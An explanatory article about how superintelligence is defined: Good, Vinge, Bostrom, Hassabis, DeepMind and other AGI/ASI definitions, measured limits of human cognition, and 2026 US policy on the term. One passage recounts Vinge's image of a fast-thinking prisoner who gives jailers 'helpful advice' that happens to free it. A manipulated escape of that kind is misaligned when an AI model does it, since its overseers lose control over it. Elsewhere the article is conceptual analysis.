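# Superintelligence as capability beyond human cognition

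## What does it mean to go beyond human cognition?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind, usually a machine, that thinks far better than people do. Most writers who use the word mean that it would far outperform people at tasks they already do, such as research, planning or programming. Some reserve the word for a machine that can do what no human mind can. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, took this stricter view in a January 2026 interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos. "We can't think in 14 dimensions or plug in weather satellites into our brains," he said, adding "not yet, anyway". He called such abilities "truly beyond human or superhuman".

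In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis distinguishes superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across the whole range of cognitive tasks. Kantrowitz told him that Sam Altman, the head of the rival company OpenAI, wished everyone would agree that the field has already passed AGI and is now on its way to superintelligence. Hassabis disagreed. For him, AGI has to include the highest human creativity, such as Einstein's and Mozart's. When Kantrowitz suggested that a machine with all of that would surely count as a superintelligence, Hassabis answered "Of course not", because individual people have done these things: "It's rare, but it's possible with the human brain architecture."

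Hassabis is therefore comparing AI with the human brain in general, so a feat that only one physicist in a century manages still counts as human. Altman used the word "superintelligence" in the same month, and Fortune (2026) explained it as AI smarter than all humans combined. That definition concerns total capability, so a machine could meet it by doing ordinary human thinking in enormous volume, with no ability that people lack. Conversely, a system that could picture fourteen dimensions but was otherwise not very capable would, at least in theory, have one of the abilities Hassabis mentions without coming close to outthinking humanity. He presumably doesn't have such a system in mind, since he places superintelligence after AGI.

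With the qualifier "not yet, anyway", Hassabis left room for human brains to change. *Google DeepMind CEO*, a report by the German news site heise, omitted the qualifier and described the two abilities as things no human would be capable of. The idea that people might themselves go beyond current human cognition is old, usually through implants or other close links between brains and computers. "Beyond human" in Hassabis's sense therefore means beyond the brains people have now, which is a weaker claim than beyond anything a human being could ever become.

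### From Good to Bostrom

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition requires the machine to far outperform the cleverest person at everything people already do intellectually, but doesn't require a new kind of thought. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to design a better one, which would design a better one again, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Any alien kind of thought would appear only in these later machines. Good guessed that people would build the first ultraintelligent machine in their own image, but he wrote of the later, machine-designed ones, "who am I to guess what principles they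 will devise?"

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good's definition at length and then distinguished two ways of being superhuman, which Good had not done. He called the "fast thinking" form weak superhumanity. He illustrated it with a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. Given a few years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. Strong superhumanity "would be more than cranking up the clock speed on a human-equivalent ...". This definition is mostly negative, and Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what such a mind would be like.

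Vinge instead imagined a dog's mind running enormously fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At the million-fold rate of his prison example, those thousand years would pass in under nine hours, and the dog would have gained only a dog's experience. Vinge added that a dog mind cleverly rewired before it was sped up might be different. So speed only changes how soon a mind reaches what its wiring allows.

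This is a good argument against the view that speed is always enough, but it gives weaker support to the idea that some possible mind could exceed ours as ours exceeds a dog's. A dog can't write down an intermediate result or follow a procedure that it doesn't yet understand. People can do both, so the comparison may not hold. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts at far higher rates than speech or writing allows, and to be able to copy parts of one self or merge them with parts of another. He also complained, fairly, that most speculation about superintelligence rested on the weak model, and the complaint still applies to much of what people write today.

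The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject its current vocabulary. His early paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* an intellect earns the name if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, a proposal to hold AI down to human limits on purpose, reproduced that definition along with the three forms that Bostrom distinguished:

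- A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster".
- A collective superintelligence is a system "composed of a large number of smaller intellects", whose performance as a whole, over many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system".
- A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

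Speed superintelligence is Vinge's weak superhumanity under another name. Quality superintelligence descends from his strong superhumanity and has the same problem, since "qualitatively smarter" doesn't specify the quality. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, gives a more useful description: such a mind carries out intellectual tasks that humans "just can't in practice", and it need not be better or faster at what humans already do. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) shortens this to a system that does what humans can't. This drops an important qualifier, "in practice", which covers both tasks that would take humans ten thousand years and tasks they couldn't do in any amount of time.

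### More of the same, or something new

*Superintelligence 5* says that a baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. It shows how these improvements differ with the example of someone looking for a fact on the internet. At ten times the speed, that person finds the fact in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching together find it only a little sooner than one, unless they find a clever way to divide the work. Nobody knows what it would mean to make the searcher ten times better in quality, because there is no obvious thing to multiply.

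Many descriptions of superintelligence are about speed and volume. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building such systems, describes machines that run hundreds of times faster than people, process vastly more data, hold far more "in mind" at once and form larger and more effective groups. People already do all of these things, but more slowly and on a smaller scale. Such machines could still be harmful, since they could, as the essay warns, supplant whole companies or nations. Holding more in mind is the hardest of these abilities to classify as a difference in degree or in kind, because a mind that can hold enough at once may notice connections that a smaller one never would.

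Even careful writers switch between the two senses. Trazzi and Yampolskiy rightly point out that a machine confined to human speed could still be superior in quality. Later they argue that an AI with ten gigabytes of storage could keep a copy of Wikipedia and so be "qualitatively superintelligent", because it would have direct access to all human knowledge. But a perfect memory for an encyclopedia is a bigger store of things people wrote and can read. If that counts as a difference in quality, the term no longer distinguishes quality from quantity.

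*Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) considers whether one program is more intelligent than another if both give the same output for every input but the first is faster. The faster program will get more done when there are deadlines, but the slower one would produce the same results given enough time. The paper adds that intelligence may have an upper bound, as chess does. Once a player makes the best possible move in every position, nobody can play better, only faster. Minds past such a bound could differ only in their speed and in the information available to them. It is much less clear than in chess whether thinking in general has such a bound, and how far below it people are.

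One rough test is whether people could match the machine on the same task if they had more time, paper and helpers. The machine was doing more of what people do if enough of these would close the gap, and something else if no amount would.

One form of superintelligence can lead to another. A very fast mind of the human type could use its extra centuries to design a mind of a better type. For this reason, *Superintelligence 5* separates direct reach, the tasks a system can do itself, from indirect reach, which includes whatever its creations can do. On Bostrom's account, the three forms differ in direct reach but share the same indirect reach. So the distinction between more and different matters mostly for what a particular machine can do and whether people could follow it, and matters less for where the world would end up after a long time.

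### Three limits

"Humans can't do this" has at least three meanings, and arguments about superintelligence often go wrong by mixing them.

The unaided limit is the limit of what one person can do in their head, without tools or help. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers is beyond it for almost everyone. The school method takes 50 × 50 = 2,500 one-digit products, arranged in fifty rows that must then be added. Working memory, the small store in which a person holds and manipulates items at one moment, can't hold that much, so the person would forget the early rows long before reaching the late ones. A rare calculating prodigy may get further, so the limit isn't exact. With a pencil, at three seconds a product, the multiplying takes about two hours and the adding perhaps as long again. A laptop does the same job in far less than a thousandth of a second. Any pocket calculator exceeds the unaided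 limit at some task, so exceeding it can't be enough to make a machine superintelligent.

A task is beyond the aided limit if people cannot do it even with writing, instruments, computers, colleagues and realistic amounts of time. One example is a computation of 10^33 steps. A computer that carries out a billion billion steps a second, about the pace of the largest scientific machines, would need about 32 million years, and a thousand such computers would need 32,000 years. No human team will finish it, whatever its budget. Yet each step can be an addition that a child could check, and people could explain exactly how to do the whole computation. A machine a billion times faster would finish in less than two weeks, so it would pass the aided limit through speed alone.

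Computers count as aids to human cognition because people build and direct them. But the machine being tested cannot count as an aid, or its owners could claim every result as their own aided work and no machine could ever pass.

Colleagues are a less dependable aid to cognition than they seem. A commenter under *Superintelligence 5* claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much, and blamed the way science is organized. Another, who had worked on the carbon material graphene, replied that the easy experiments get used up and each new one is harder. The first commenter's data are not in the thread, so the figure deserves little weight, but either explanation would mean that adding people raises the limit of aided human cognition only slowly. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential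 Risk?* (2022) points out that human cognition depends on the brain even when people work in groups and with technology, a constraint that reorganizing science would not remove.

A thought experiment in *Human ≠ AGI* shows how far apart the unaided and aided limits are. It imagines one agent with every ability of existing AI systems. The paper argues that this agent would, on average, outperform any single person across all possible problems, "but perhaps not humanity as a whole". The agent would come close to meeting Good's definition, which compares the machine with any one man, but it might not exceed the aided limit.

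Something is beyond the limit of human understanding if no human could grasp it even with the best possible explanation. Any example has to be hypothetical, such as a true theory of physics that a machine uses with complete success but no human could learn, however gifted the student or patient the teacher. The theory would have to contain an idea that can't be broken into parts small enough for a human to understand. A theory doesn't qualify merely because nobody has found it yet or because only a dozen specialists follow it. A billion-page proof doesn't qualify either if a person could understand any page of it and see how the pages fit together.

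The unaided and aided limits concern what people can do, and the limit of understanding concerns what they can grasp. A task can be beyond one kind of limit without being beyond the other, so the three limits don't form a single scale. People understand the 10^33-step computation perfectly well but can't carry it out. With the unlearnable theory, they might work through the equations by rote and get correct predictions every time without knowing why they are correct.

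Hassabis's own examples, picturing fourteen dimensions and feeling a weather satellite's readings as a sense, are both beyond what people can do unaided. But mathematicians already calculate in fourteen dimensions with ordinary algebra, and forecasters use satellite data every day, so people with tools can do some version of both. It is unclear from his remark whether picturing or sensing these things directly would only be more convenient, or would give a kind of insight that algebra and weather maps don't.

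None of these limits has an exact position. Trazzi and Yampolskiy argue that fully specifying the limits of human cognition is at least as hard as building a machine that can pass for a person in any conversation, since the specification would have to predict which questions people can answer and what they would say. This vagueness matters little for the unaided and aided limits. Machines passed the unaided limit long ago, in arithmetic among other tasks, and enough speed would plausibly carry one past the aided limit. The dispute is mostly about the limit of understanding. Some hold that a human could come to understand anything another mind can, given time and a good enough explanation. Others think it would be a strange piece of luck if a brain that evolved for other purposes could grasp everything. If the first view is right, "truly beyond human" means only more speed, more memory and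 better inputs, and people could eventually follow whatever the machine had found.

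## How does this differ from artificial general intelligence?

Most definitions of AGI compare a machine with people at tasks that people already do. Most definitions of superintelligence only raise that standard, though Hassabis's stricter sense is an exception. Whether the two differ in kind or only in degree depends on whose definitions one uses. Definitions also differ on which humans set the standard and how many tasks a machine must master. Even within Google DeepMind, Hassabis and two groups of his researchers have set quite different thresholds for AGI.

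### Which humans set the standard

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI in the early 2000s, described it as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), which Legg co-wrote, reviews nine definitions of AGI and finds this one ambiguous about which tasks and which people it refers to.

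OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that can "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Humans" could mean average workers or the best in each trade. Morris and colleagues think the charter best fits a machine that performs in the top one percent. According to leaked documents mentioned in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft dropped the comparison with people and defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. The same chapter argues that there is no single "human level", because people differ so much at any given kind of mental work.

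Hassabis avoids this vagueness by using the best people there have ever been as his standard for AGI. In his full answer, which Kantrowitz published in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, the machine would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture and not merely prove one, produce a new theory of physics as Einstein did with general relativity, and create a new genre of art. It would need the potential to do this "across all these domains". He also wants physical intelligence, and mentions elite athletes. Matching Einstein at physics alone would therefore not be enough, and a machine that matched the best people in every field would only just qualify. In January 2026 he thought such a system was five to ten years away.

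Hassabis doesn't call that superintelligence, because individual people have managed each of these feats. Nobody has managed all of them, though, and a single mind with the highest human ability in physics, music and number theory might notice connections between fields that no specialist could. Hassabis could reply that this is still a collection of human abilities. That is consistent, but it means that his AGI would already outclass every individual person overall, so much of what other people call superintelligence is only AGI to him.

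*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a much lower and more exact standard. It defines AGI as a machine whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of "a well-educated adult". It explicitly rules out using "a superhuman aggregate of all well-educated individuals' combined knowledge and skills" as the standard, which is close to what Hassabis wants.

"A Definition of AGI" measures how close AI models are to artificial general intelligence using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. The paper adapts the tests psychologists give to people and scores models on ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing,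 auditory processing and speed. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. These scores are from October 2025, and stronger models have appeared since.

The scale stops at 100%, so it can't measure how far a machine exceeds human ability. Once a machine has full marks for working memory, a thousandfold increase in capacity adds nothing to its score. The method also misses abilities that nobody has. Psychologists identified the abilities it covers by finding which test scores rise and fall together from person to person. If everyone scores zero on a task, the scores don't vary, so this analysis can't detect the ability the task requires.

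Hendrycks and colleagues left out senses for a different reason. They wanted to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors", so a machine that took in weather-satellite data as a sense, to use Hassabis's example, would get no credit for it. This is reasonable for a definition of human-level AI, but it means the score can't be used to detect superintelligence as Hassabis describes it.

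*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, rates this standard highly for naming its reference group precisely. But it notes that the definition leaves open whether a machine qualifies if it performs well only when someone prompts it.

### Performance crossed with breadth

Morris and colleagues replaced the single threshold with a grid. One side of the grid is performance. An Emerging system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. Competent, Expert and Exceptional systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. The percentiles include only people who have the skill in question, so a machine that writes English is compared with adults who are literate and fluent in English.

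The grid's other axis is breadth, which is either narrow or general. To be rated at a given level, a general system has to reach it on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, though it may do better on some. *Levels of AGI* doesn't specify what share of tasks counts as most, but suggests a very high percentage, though probably not 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. As of September 2023, it rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging. Narrow systems already existed at every level, including two rated Superhuman, the chess program Stockfish and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a general system at the Superhuman level.

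Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed five levels of generality rather than a two-way split between narrow and general systems. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes their proposal as a criticism of that split. At one of the higher levels, a system can operate in the majority of human cognitive task domains, so even this finer scale defines generality in terms of human domains.

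Morris and colleagues suggest that an ASI might have abilities people lack, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals, making high-quality predictions from large volumes of data, or communicating with animals. Any such skill would automatically count as outperforming all humans, who "fundamentally cannot do such tasks". But Morris and colleagues write that superhuman systems *may* have these skills, so a machine without any of them could still qualify as an ASI.

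The examples are also weaker than the word "fundamentally" suggests. People already make predictions from data, so better predictions would improve on a human skill. People can't decode brain signals unaided, but scientists with scanners and computers can decode some of them. Talking with animals is perhaps the best of the three examples, but nobody knows whether people are incapable of it or just haven't worked out how.

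The percentiles also lose their meaning when no human can do a task, because there are no skilled adults to compare with and any success outperforms 100% of humans. A machine that correctly interpreted one whale call in twenty might be rated Superhuman at that task despite getting the other nineteen wrong. Outperforming everyone is a much higher standard in chess, which millions of people play and some play superbly, than in a task nobody can do. The grid already requires some judgment beyond the percentiles, since "Levels of AGI" puts calculator software at Level 0, "No AI", although a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic.

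### The moving human baseline

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses AGI for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI for one that outperforms large collectives of experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. A system that performs at expert level on every task, but no higher, falls in between. The paper treats its AGI as the same thing as Competent AGI in the Levels of AGI grid, which isn't quite right, because Competent AGI is measured against the median skilled adult. In programming, that is a working programmer, while the median adult can't program at all.

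Being superhuman at one thing is not enough for this kind of ASI, so Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo. They describe AlphaGo as superhuman at Go, although Morris and colleagues had rated it one level lower, as Exceptional. Legg and Allan Dafoe co-wrote both papers. The disagreement doesn't matter for Genewein and colleagues' purposes, because they want only a rough division. They take the idea of a continuum from the Legg-Hutter measure, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, and place AGI and ASI far apart on it.

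One proposed threshold for artificial superintelligence (ASI) is based on a thought experiment in which tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts work on a single problem for ten years. They have the technology and "cultural artifacts" of 2010, including its textbooks and education. An ASI must reliably outperform this group and work faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more", so it would have about a year at most. If the group has 30,000 members, the machine has to beat 300,000 years of expert labour. The group is comparable to an entire specialized research field or a large corporation, but the people can be organized in whatever way works best, whether as a huge team or one brilliant individual.

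Genewein and colleagues limit the group to tools from 2010 because better tools make people more capable. Predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence was extremely hard for experts in 2010, but today a student with AlphaFold can do it for many proteins. AlphaFold could at best draw against people who also had AlphaFold, and the same would be true of any ASI that people were free to build and use. Genewein and colleagues say this is clearly against the spirit of the term. They judge that with 2010 tools and only ten years, the group couldn't build an ASI first and use it to solve the problem.

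They don't explain why they chose 2010. It is a convenient year because people already had computers and the internet, but the rise of modern AI only began around 2012. It is less clear whether the experts may invent new tools during their ten years. The world went from 2010 technology to a highly accurate AlphaFold in about a decade, though far more people worked on the necessary chips and algorithms than the imagined group contains. If the group may invent tools, AlphaFold might not clearly beat it even at protein prediction. If it may not, the group is weaker than any real research field, so the standard is easier to meet.

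The paper also considers a definition that doesn't depend on a date. A machine would be an ASI if it performed virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. The people can use the machine, so the test is whether they still add anything. The paper says this standard could be much higher than its own, because people might go on contributing to powerful AI for a long time. It also raises the concern that readers would forget that people are still needed to use an ASI for things they find worthwhile. This definition doesn't require non-human thought either, since people might have nothing to add simply because they were too slow.

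Other definitions use a baseline that can change. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans compared with an AI should have tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. They would judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, because that is the realistic alternative. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) goes further and allows "best-in-class automated baselines" to replace human experts in the comparison. A superintelligence at the top of this scale must outperform its competitors in every tested family of tasks and keep improving itself at an increasing rate.

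On that scale, the machine counts as better when its average lead, divided by the standard error of that lead, reaches a set value such as 2. This establishes that the lead is real, but it may still be small. Suppose the lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points. Over 10,000 tasks the standard error is 10/√10,000 = 0.1 points, so an average lead of 0.2 points is enough, which is far smaller than the gap Genewein and colleagues have in mind.

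For someone deciding whether to use a machine, it makes sense to compare it with what people can do now. A baseline from a fixed date is better for judging whether a machine exceeds human cognition, because otherwise earlier machines raise the standard it has to meet. But a fixed baseline goes out of date. By 2040, an ordinary company with ordinary software might outperform the experts of 2010, even though nobody would call the company superintelligent.

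The table compares the main definitions.

| Definition | Which humans set the standard | How broad the tasks are | Whether it requires abilities humans lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis: AGI | The best people in history, in every field | All human cognitive abilities, plus physical skill | No |
| Hassabis: superintelligence | The human brain as it is now | Not specified | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: AGI | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | No, and the tests can't detect them |
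| Morris and colleagues: Competent AGI | The median skilled adult | Most non-physical tasks | No |
| Morris and colleagues: ASI | Everyone | A wide range of non-physical tasks | No, but it may have them |
| Genewein and colleagues: AGI | The median human | Most cognitive tasks | No |
| Genewein and colleagues: ASI | Tens of thousands of experts with ten years and 2010 technology | Virtually all tasks of human interest | No |

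Writers can label the same machine differently. *Keep the Future Human* reserves "full" AGI for a system that does everything even the most capable people do, without help or oversight. Genewein and colleagues would consider that machine well beyond AGI, while Hassabis might say it had just reached AGI.

*Human ≠ AGI* rejects human ability as the standard for AGI. In its example, a customer's new AI fails at two tasks, and the makers explain that the system is human-level and most people can't do those tasks either. The paper argues that such a system isn't general, because people aren't, and that a general intelligence would also have to handle tasks outside the human range. On this view, AGI already includes abilities that people lack, so those abilities can't distinguish superintelligence from it. That is a fair reading of "general", but none of the definitions in the table follows it.

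### Superintelligence in American law

In September 2026 the US government adopted the word with a meaning unrelated to any of these standards. President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) described the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art". According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the new term for now means exactly what "artificial intelligence" means in existing law.

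That meaning is very broad. The U.S. Code, at *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for human-defined objectives. An email spam filter or a program that recommends films plausibly fits. Trump's own explanation was more ambitious. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes him as saying "This is extreme intelligence. It's superior intelligence" (false start omitted).

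The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence. Arnold & Porter note that only Congress can change the existing definition.

On the day of the order, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's extensive quotes from the accord cover internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards, but don't define super intelligence or set a level of ability at which the commitments begin.

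Two companion bills in Congress, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, would ban superintelligence outright. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that they would also pause the development of systems whose training takes more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process is in place. This threshold measures the computation used in training, which is at best a rough guide to a system's abilities and can't show whether they are at a human level. Landes doesn't give the permanent ban's definition of superintelligence. The ban would need its own, because under the executive order's definition it would also prohibit spam filters.

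### Where the two ideas come apart

Suppose engineers could copy the leading experts in every field into computers, exactly as they are. For any problem, they could run 30,000 copies of the most suitable experts at a hundred times normal speed, so that ten years of work took about five weeks. On problems that need thought more than slow physical experiments, the copies would easily meet the standard of Genewein and colleagues. But no copy could have a thought that its original couldn't have had with enough time, so by Hassabis's definition the system would be an extraordinarily productive AGI.

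A weather model is nearly the reverse, since it takes in satellite measurements that humans can't sense but can't write a sentence or play draughts. Morris and colleagues could rate it as narrow and Superhuman, and Genewein and colleagues would exclude it from ASI for the same reason as AlphaFold. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes Bostrom's observation that many machines and nonhuman animals already perform "at superhuman levels in narrow domains". His first example is bats, and nobody considers bats superintelligent because they have sonar.

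A machine could be about as good as the median person at most cognitive tasks but also able to picture fourteen-dimensional objects as easily as people picture a cube. It would be an AGI by the median-human standard, and a good expert in almost any field would outperform it, yet it would have an ability that the 30,000 copied experts lack. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since current systems already are, so a lopsided machine roughly like this one is plausible. Hassabis treats superintelligence as something that comes after AGI, but particular non-human abilities could arrive before AGI, along with it, or never.

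## Which limits does the human brain have, and how much room lies above them?

Researchers have put numbers on three limits of human thinking: how many items people can hold in mind, how many variables they can relate to one another at once, and how quickly they can choose between actions. All the numbers are small. Practice, paper and computers help people get past each limit to some extent, but they help least with relating variables.

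### Holding things in mind

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) compares two kinds of experiment. In one, people hear a tone and identify it from a set they have learned. They rarely make mistakes with a handful of tones, but as the set grows they start to mix them up, and the information they pick up levels off at about 2.5 bits per judgment. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so 2.5 bits can distinguish about six tones (2^2.5). In the other, people repeat back a list they have just heard, and they typically manage about seven items.

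But seven items can carry very different amounts of information. Someone who learns to read the binary digits 101 as 5 and 110 as 6 can remember 21 ones and zeros as seven digits. Miller called this recoding and the resulting units chunks. People can remember only a few chunks, but they can learn to put more into each one.

Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that short-term memory holds only about four chunks. He thought Miller's figure of seven was probably a rhetorical device, and that people reach it only with help from other processes. For example, someone might recall eight items by silently repeating five while holding the other three in mind. Cowan therefore looked for experiments that limit grouping and rehearsal. In some, participants see a large array of items too briefly to group them. In others, they repeat a single word while the list is presented,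 which stops them from rehearsing it. In a third kind, researchers look for the number of items beyond which people suddenly get slower or less accurate at a task, such as counting dots on a screen. The averages were three to five chunks, and individuals ranged from two to six.

The letters "fbicbsibmirs" are too many to hold in mind until one notices that they spell FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS, which makes four chunks. Chess experts also benefit from chunking. Cowan cites studies by Gobet and Simon in which experts had larger chunks than other players, but not more of them. In theory a chunk can grow without limit, because it takes up one place in mind however much it contains. But to form a new chunk on the spot, a person must hold all its parts in mind at once, so each step can join only about four things. People can therefore learn something of almost any size if it breaks down into small groups,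 but this method would not work for an idea with ten parts that made sense only together.

Working memory is limited to four chunks only when it is unaided. Writing removes this limit almost completely, and people can also learn to keep track of some digits on their fingers.

Psychologists still disagree about the capacity of working memory and about what that number measures. Cowan listed seven opposing views, including that short-term memories are limited by fading over time rather than by space, and that different kinds of material have separate limits. More than twenty years later, *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) reported experiments comparing a four-unit model with a seven-unit one.

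In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) proposed that the limit on working memory applies to temporary links, such as the link between a word and its place in a list, rather than to the items themselves. He gave people word lists of different lengths and tested them on one randomly selected word from each. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but when they chose the wrong word, it was nearly always another from the same list. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of where each one belonged.

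### Relating several things at once

Reasoning depends heavily on such links. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and three colleagues tested how many variables people can consider together. Their 30 participants were academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with the kind of data used, so they should have been unusually good at the task.

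Each problem combined a bar graph of invented data on an everyday topic with a description that the participant had to complete. Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. That is a two-way interaction, because the effect of freshness depends on the flavour. In a three-way interaction, the strength of this dependence changes with a third variable, such as whether the cake has icing. Every variable had two values, so each extra variable doubled the number of bars, from four for a two-way interaction to 32 for a five-way one.

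The harder problems could have been harder only because they had more to read. To rule this out, the researchers compared one three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions, which also needed eight bars and about as much text to present.

Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on the five-way interaction. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) quotes one comment about the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

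Participants could see all the information the whole time, so forgetting can't explain this result, and using paper just to store information would not have helped them. Paper does help if people use it to break the problem into steps. To calculate a five-way interaction, for example, they can subtract the 32 bars in pairs to get 16 differences, subtract those in pairs to get eight, and so on until one number is left. If that number isn't zero, the data contain a five-way interaction. A child could do these 31 subtractions, and a spreadsheet does them instantly. Someone who follows these steps knows how large the interaction is, but may still be unable to say what it means.

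Chunking helps here too. Speed relates a distance to a time, but a driver treats it as a single quantity and can relate it to other things. Chunking works best with familiar relations, and the ones involving Halford's cakes were new to everyone.

Diagrams seem to help as well, though it is unclear by how much. *What experiments would demonstrate "upper limits of augmented working memory?"* (Raemon, 2019) describes a colleague's diagram of what makes teams productive. Raemon could follow any part of it but couldn't explain the whole, even with the drawing in view. He asked whether researchers had measured how far such aids raise the number of relations people can reason about. Commenters suggested techniques, such as plotting two variables at a time, but offered no measurements. One commenter pointed out that plotting pairs loses the more complicated relationships.

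Halford drew a much larger conclusion from his results, telling the university that people would be unable to understand the world if it had five dimensions. The experiment doesn't support this. It tested whether people could interpret an unfamiliar relation as a whole, and mathematicians can use algebra to work with even fourteen dimensions.

The number of variables a person can consider at once is a better candidate than memory span for a limit on how complicated a single thought can be. In *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007) proposed that the limit on how many items people can keep active in memory is related to the limit on how many relationships between elements they can reason about. If so, a mind with a larger working memory might also have more complicated thoughts. This hypothesis is about human brains and may not apply to machines.

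### Ten bits a second

Human behaviour is also slow. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that it runs at about 10 bits a second, whether people are typing, playing a video game or memorizing cards. They calculate the rate from the number of different actions a person could have taken in a given time.

An advanced typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. If the dozens of keys on a keyboard were all equally likely, each keystroke would carry five or six bits. Typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when they have to type random characters.

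Fingers don't seem to be the bottleneck. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and one record holder studied his for about 5.5 seconds, so he took in 65 ÷ 5.5 = 11.8 bits a second without having to make the moves yet. These are some of Zheng and Meister's figures:

| Activity | Bits a second |
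|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorizing a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognizing objects | 30 to 50 |

The figure of about 10 bits a second is rough, since the highest rates are ten times the lowest. In a more recent study, *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people pointing at targets with a mouse managed 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second, which is at the low end of the range.

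Training greatly improves what people can do but raises this rate much less. The record holder for binary digits recalled 1,467 of them after five minutes of study, far more than an untrained person could, yet this was the slowest rate in the table. At 10 bits a second for 16 waking hours a day, a person would process about 1.7 × 10^10 bits, or two gigabytes, in 80 years. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* gives an upper bound on the brain's storage: about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, at about five bits each. That comes to roughly 60 terabytes, some 30,000 times the lifetime total. If these figures are even roughly right, people don't live long enough to fill their long-term storage.

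The senses receive much more information. Zheng and Meister estimate that one colour-sensing cell in the eye transmits about 270 bits a second. An eye has some six million of these cells, so together they could transmit 1.6 billion bits a second. This is about a hundred million times the rate of behaviour, a ratio Zheng and Meister call perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science.

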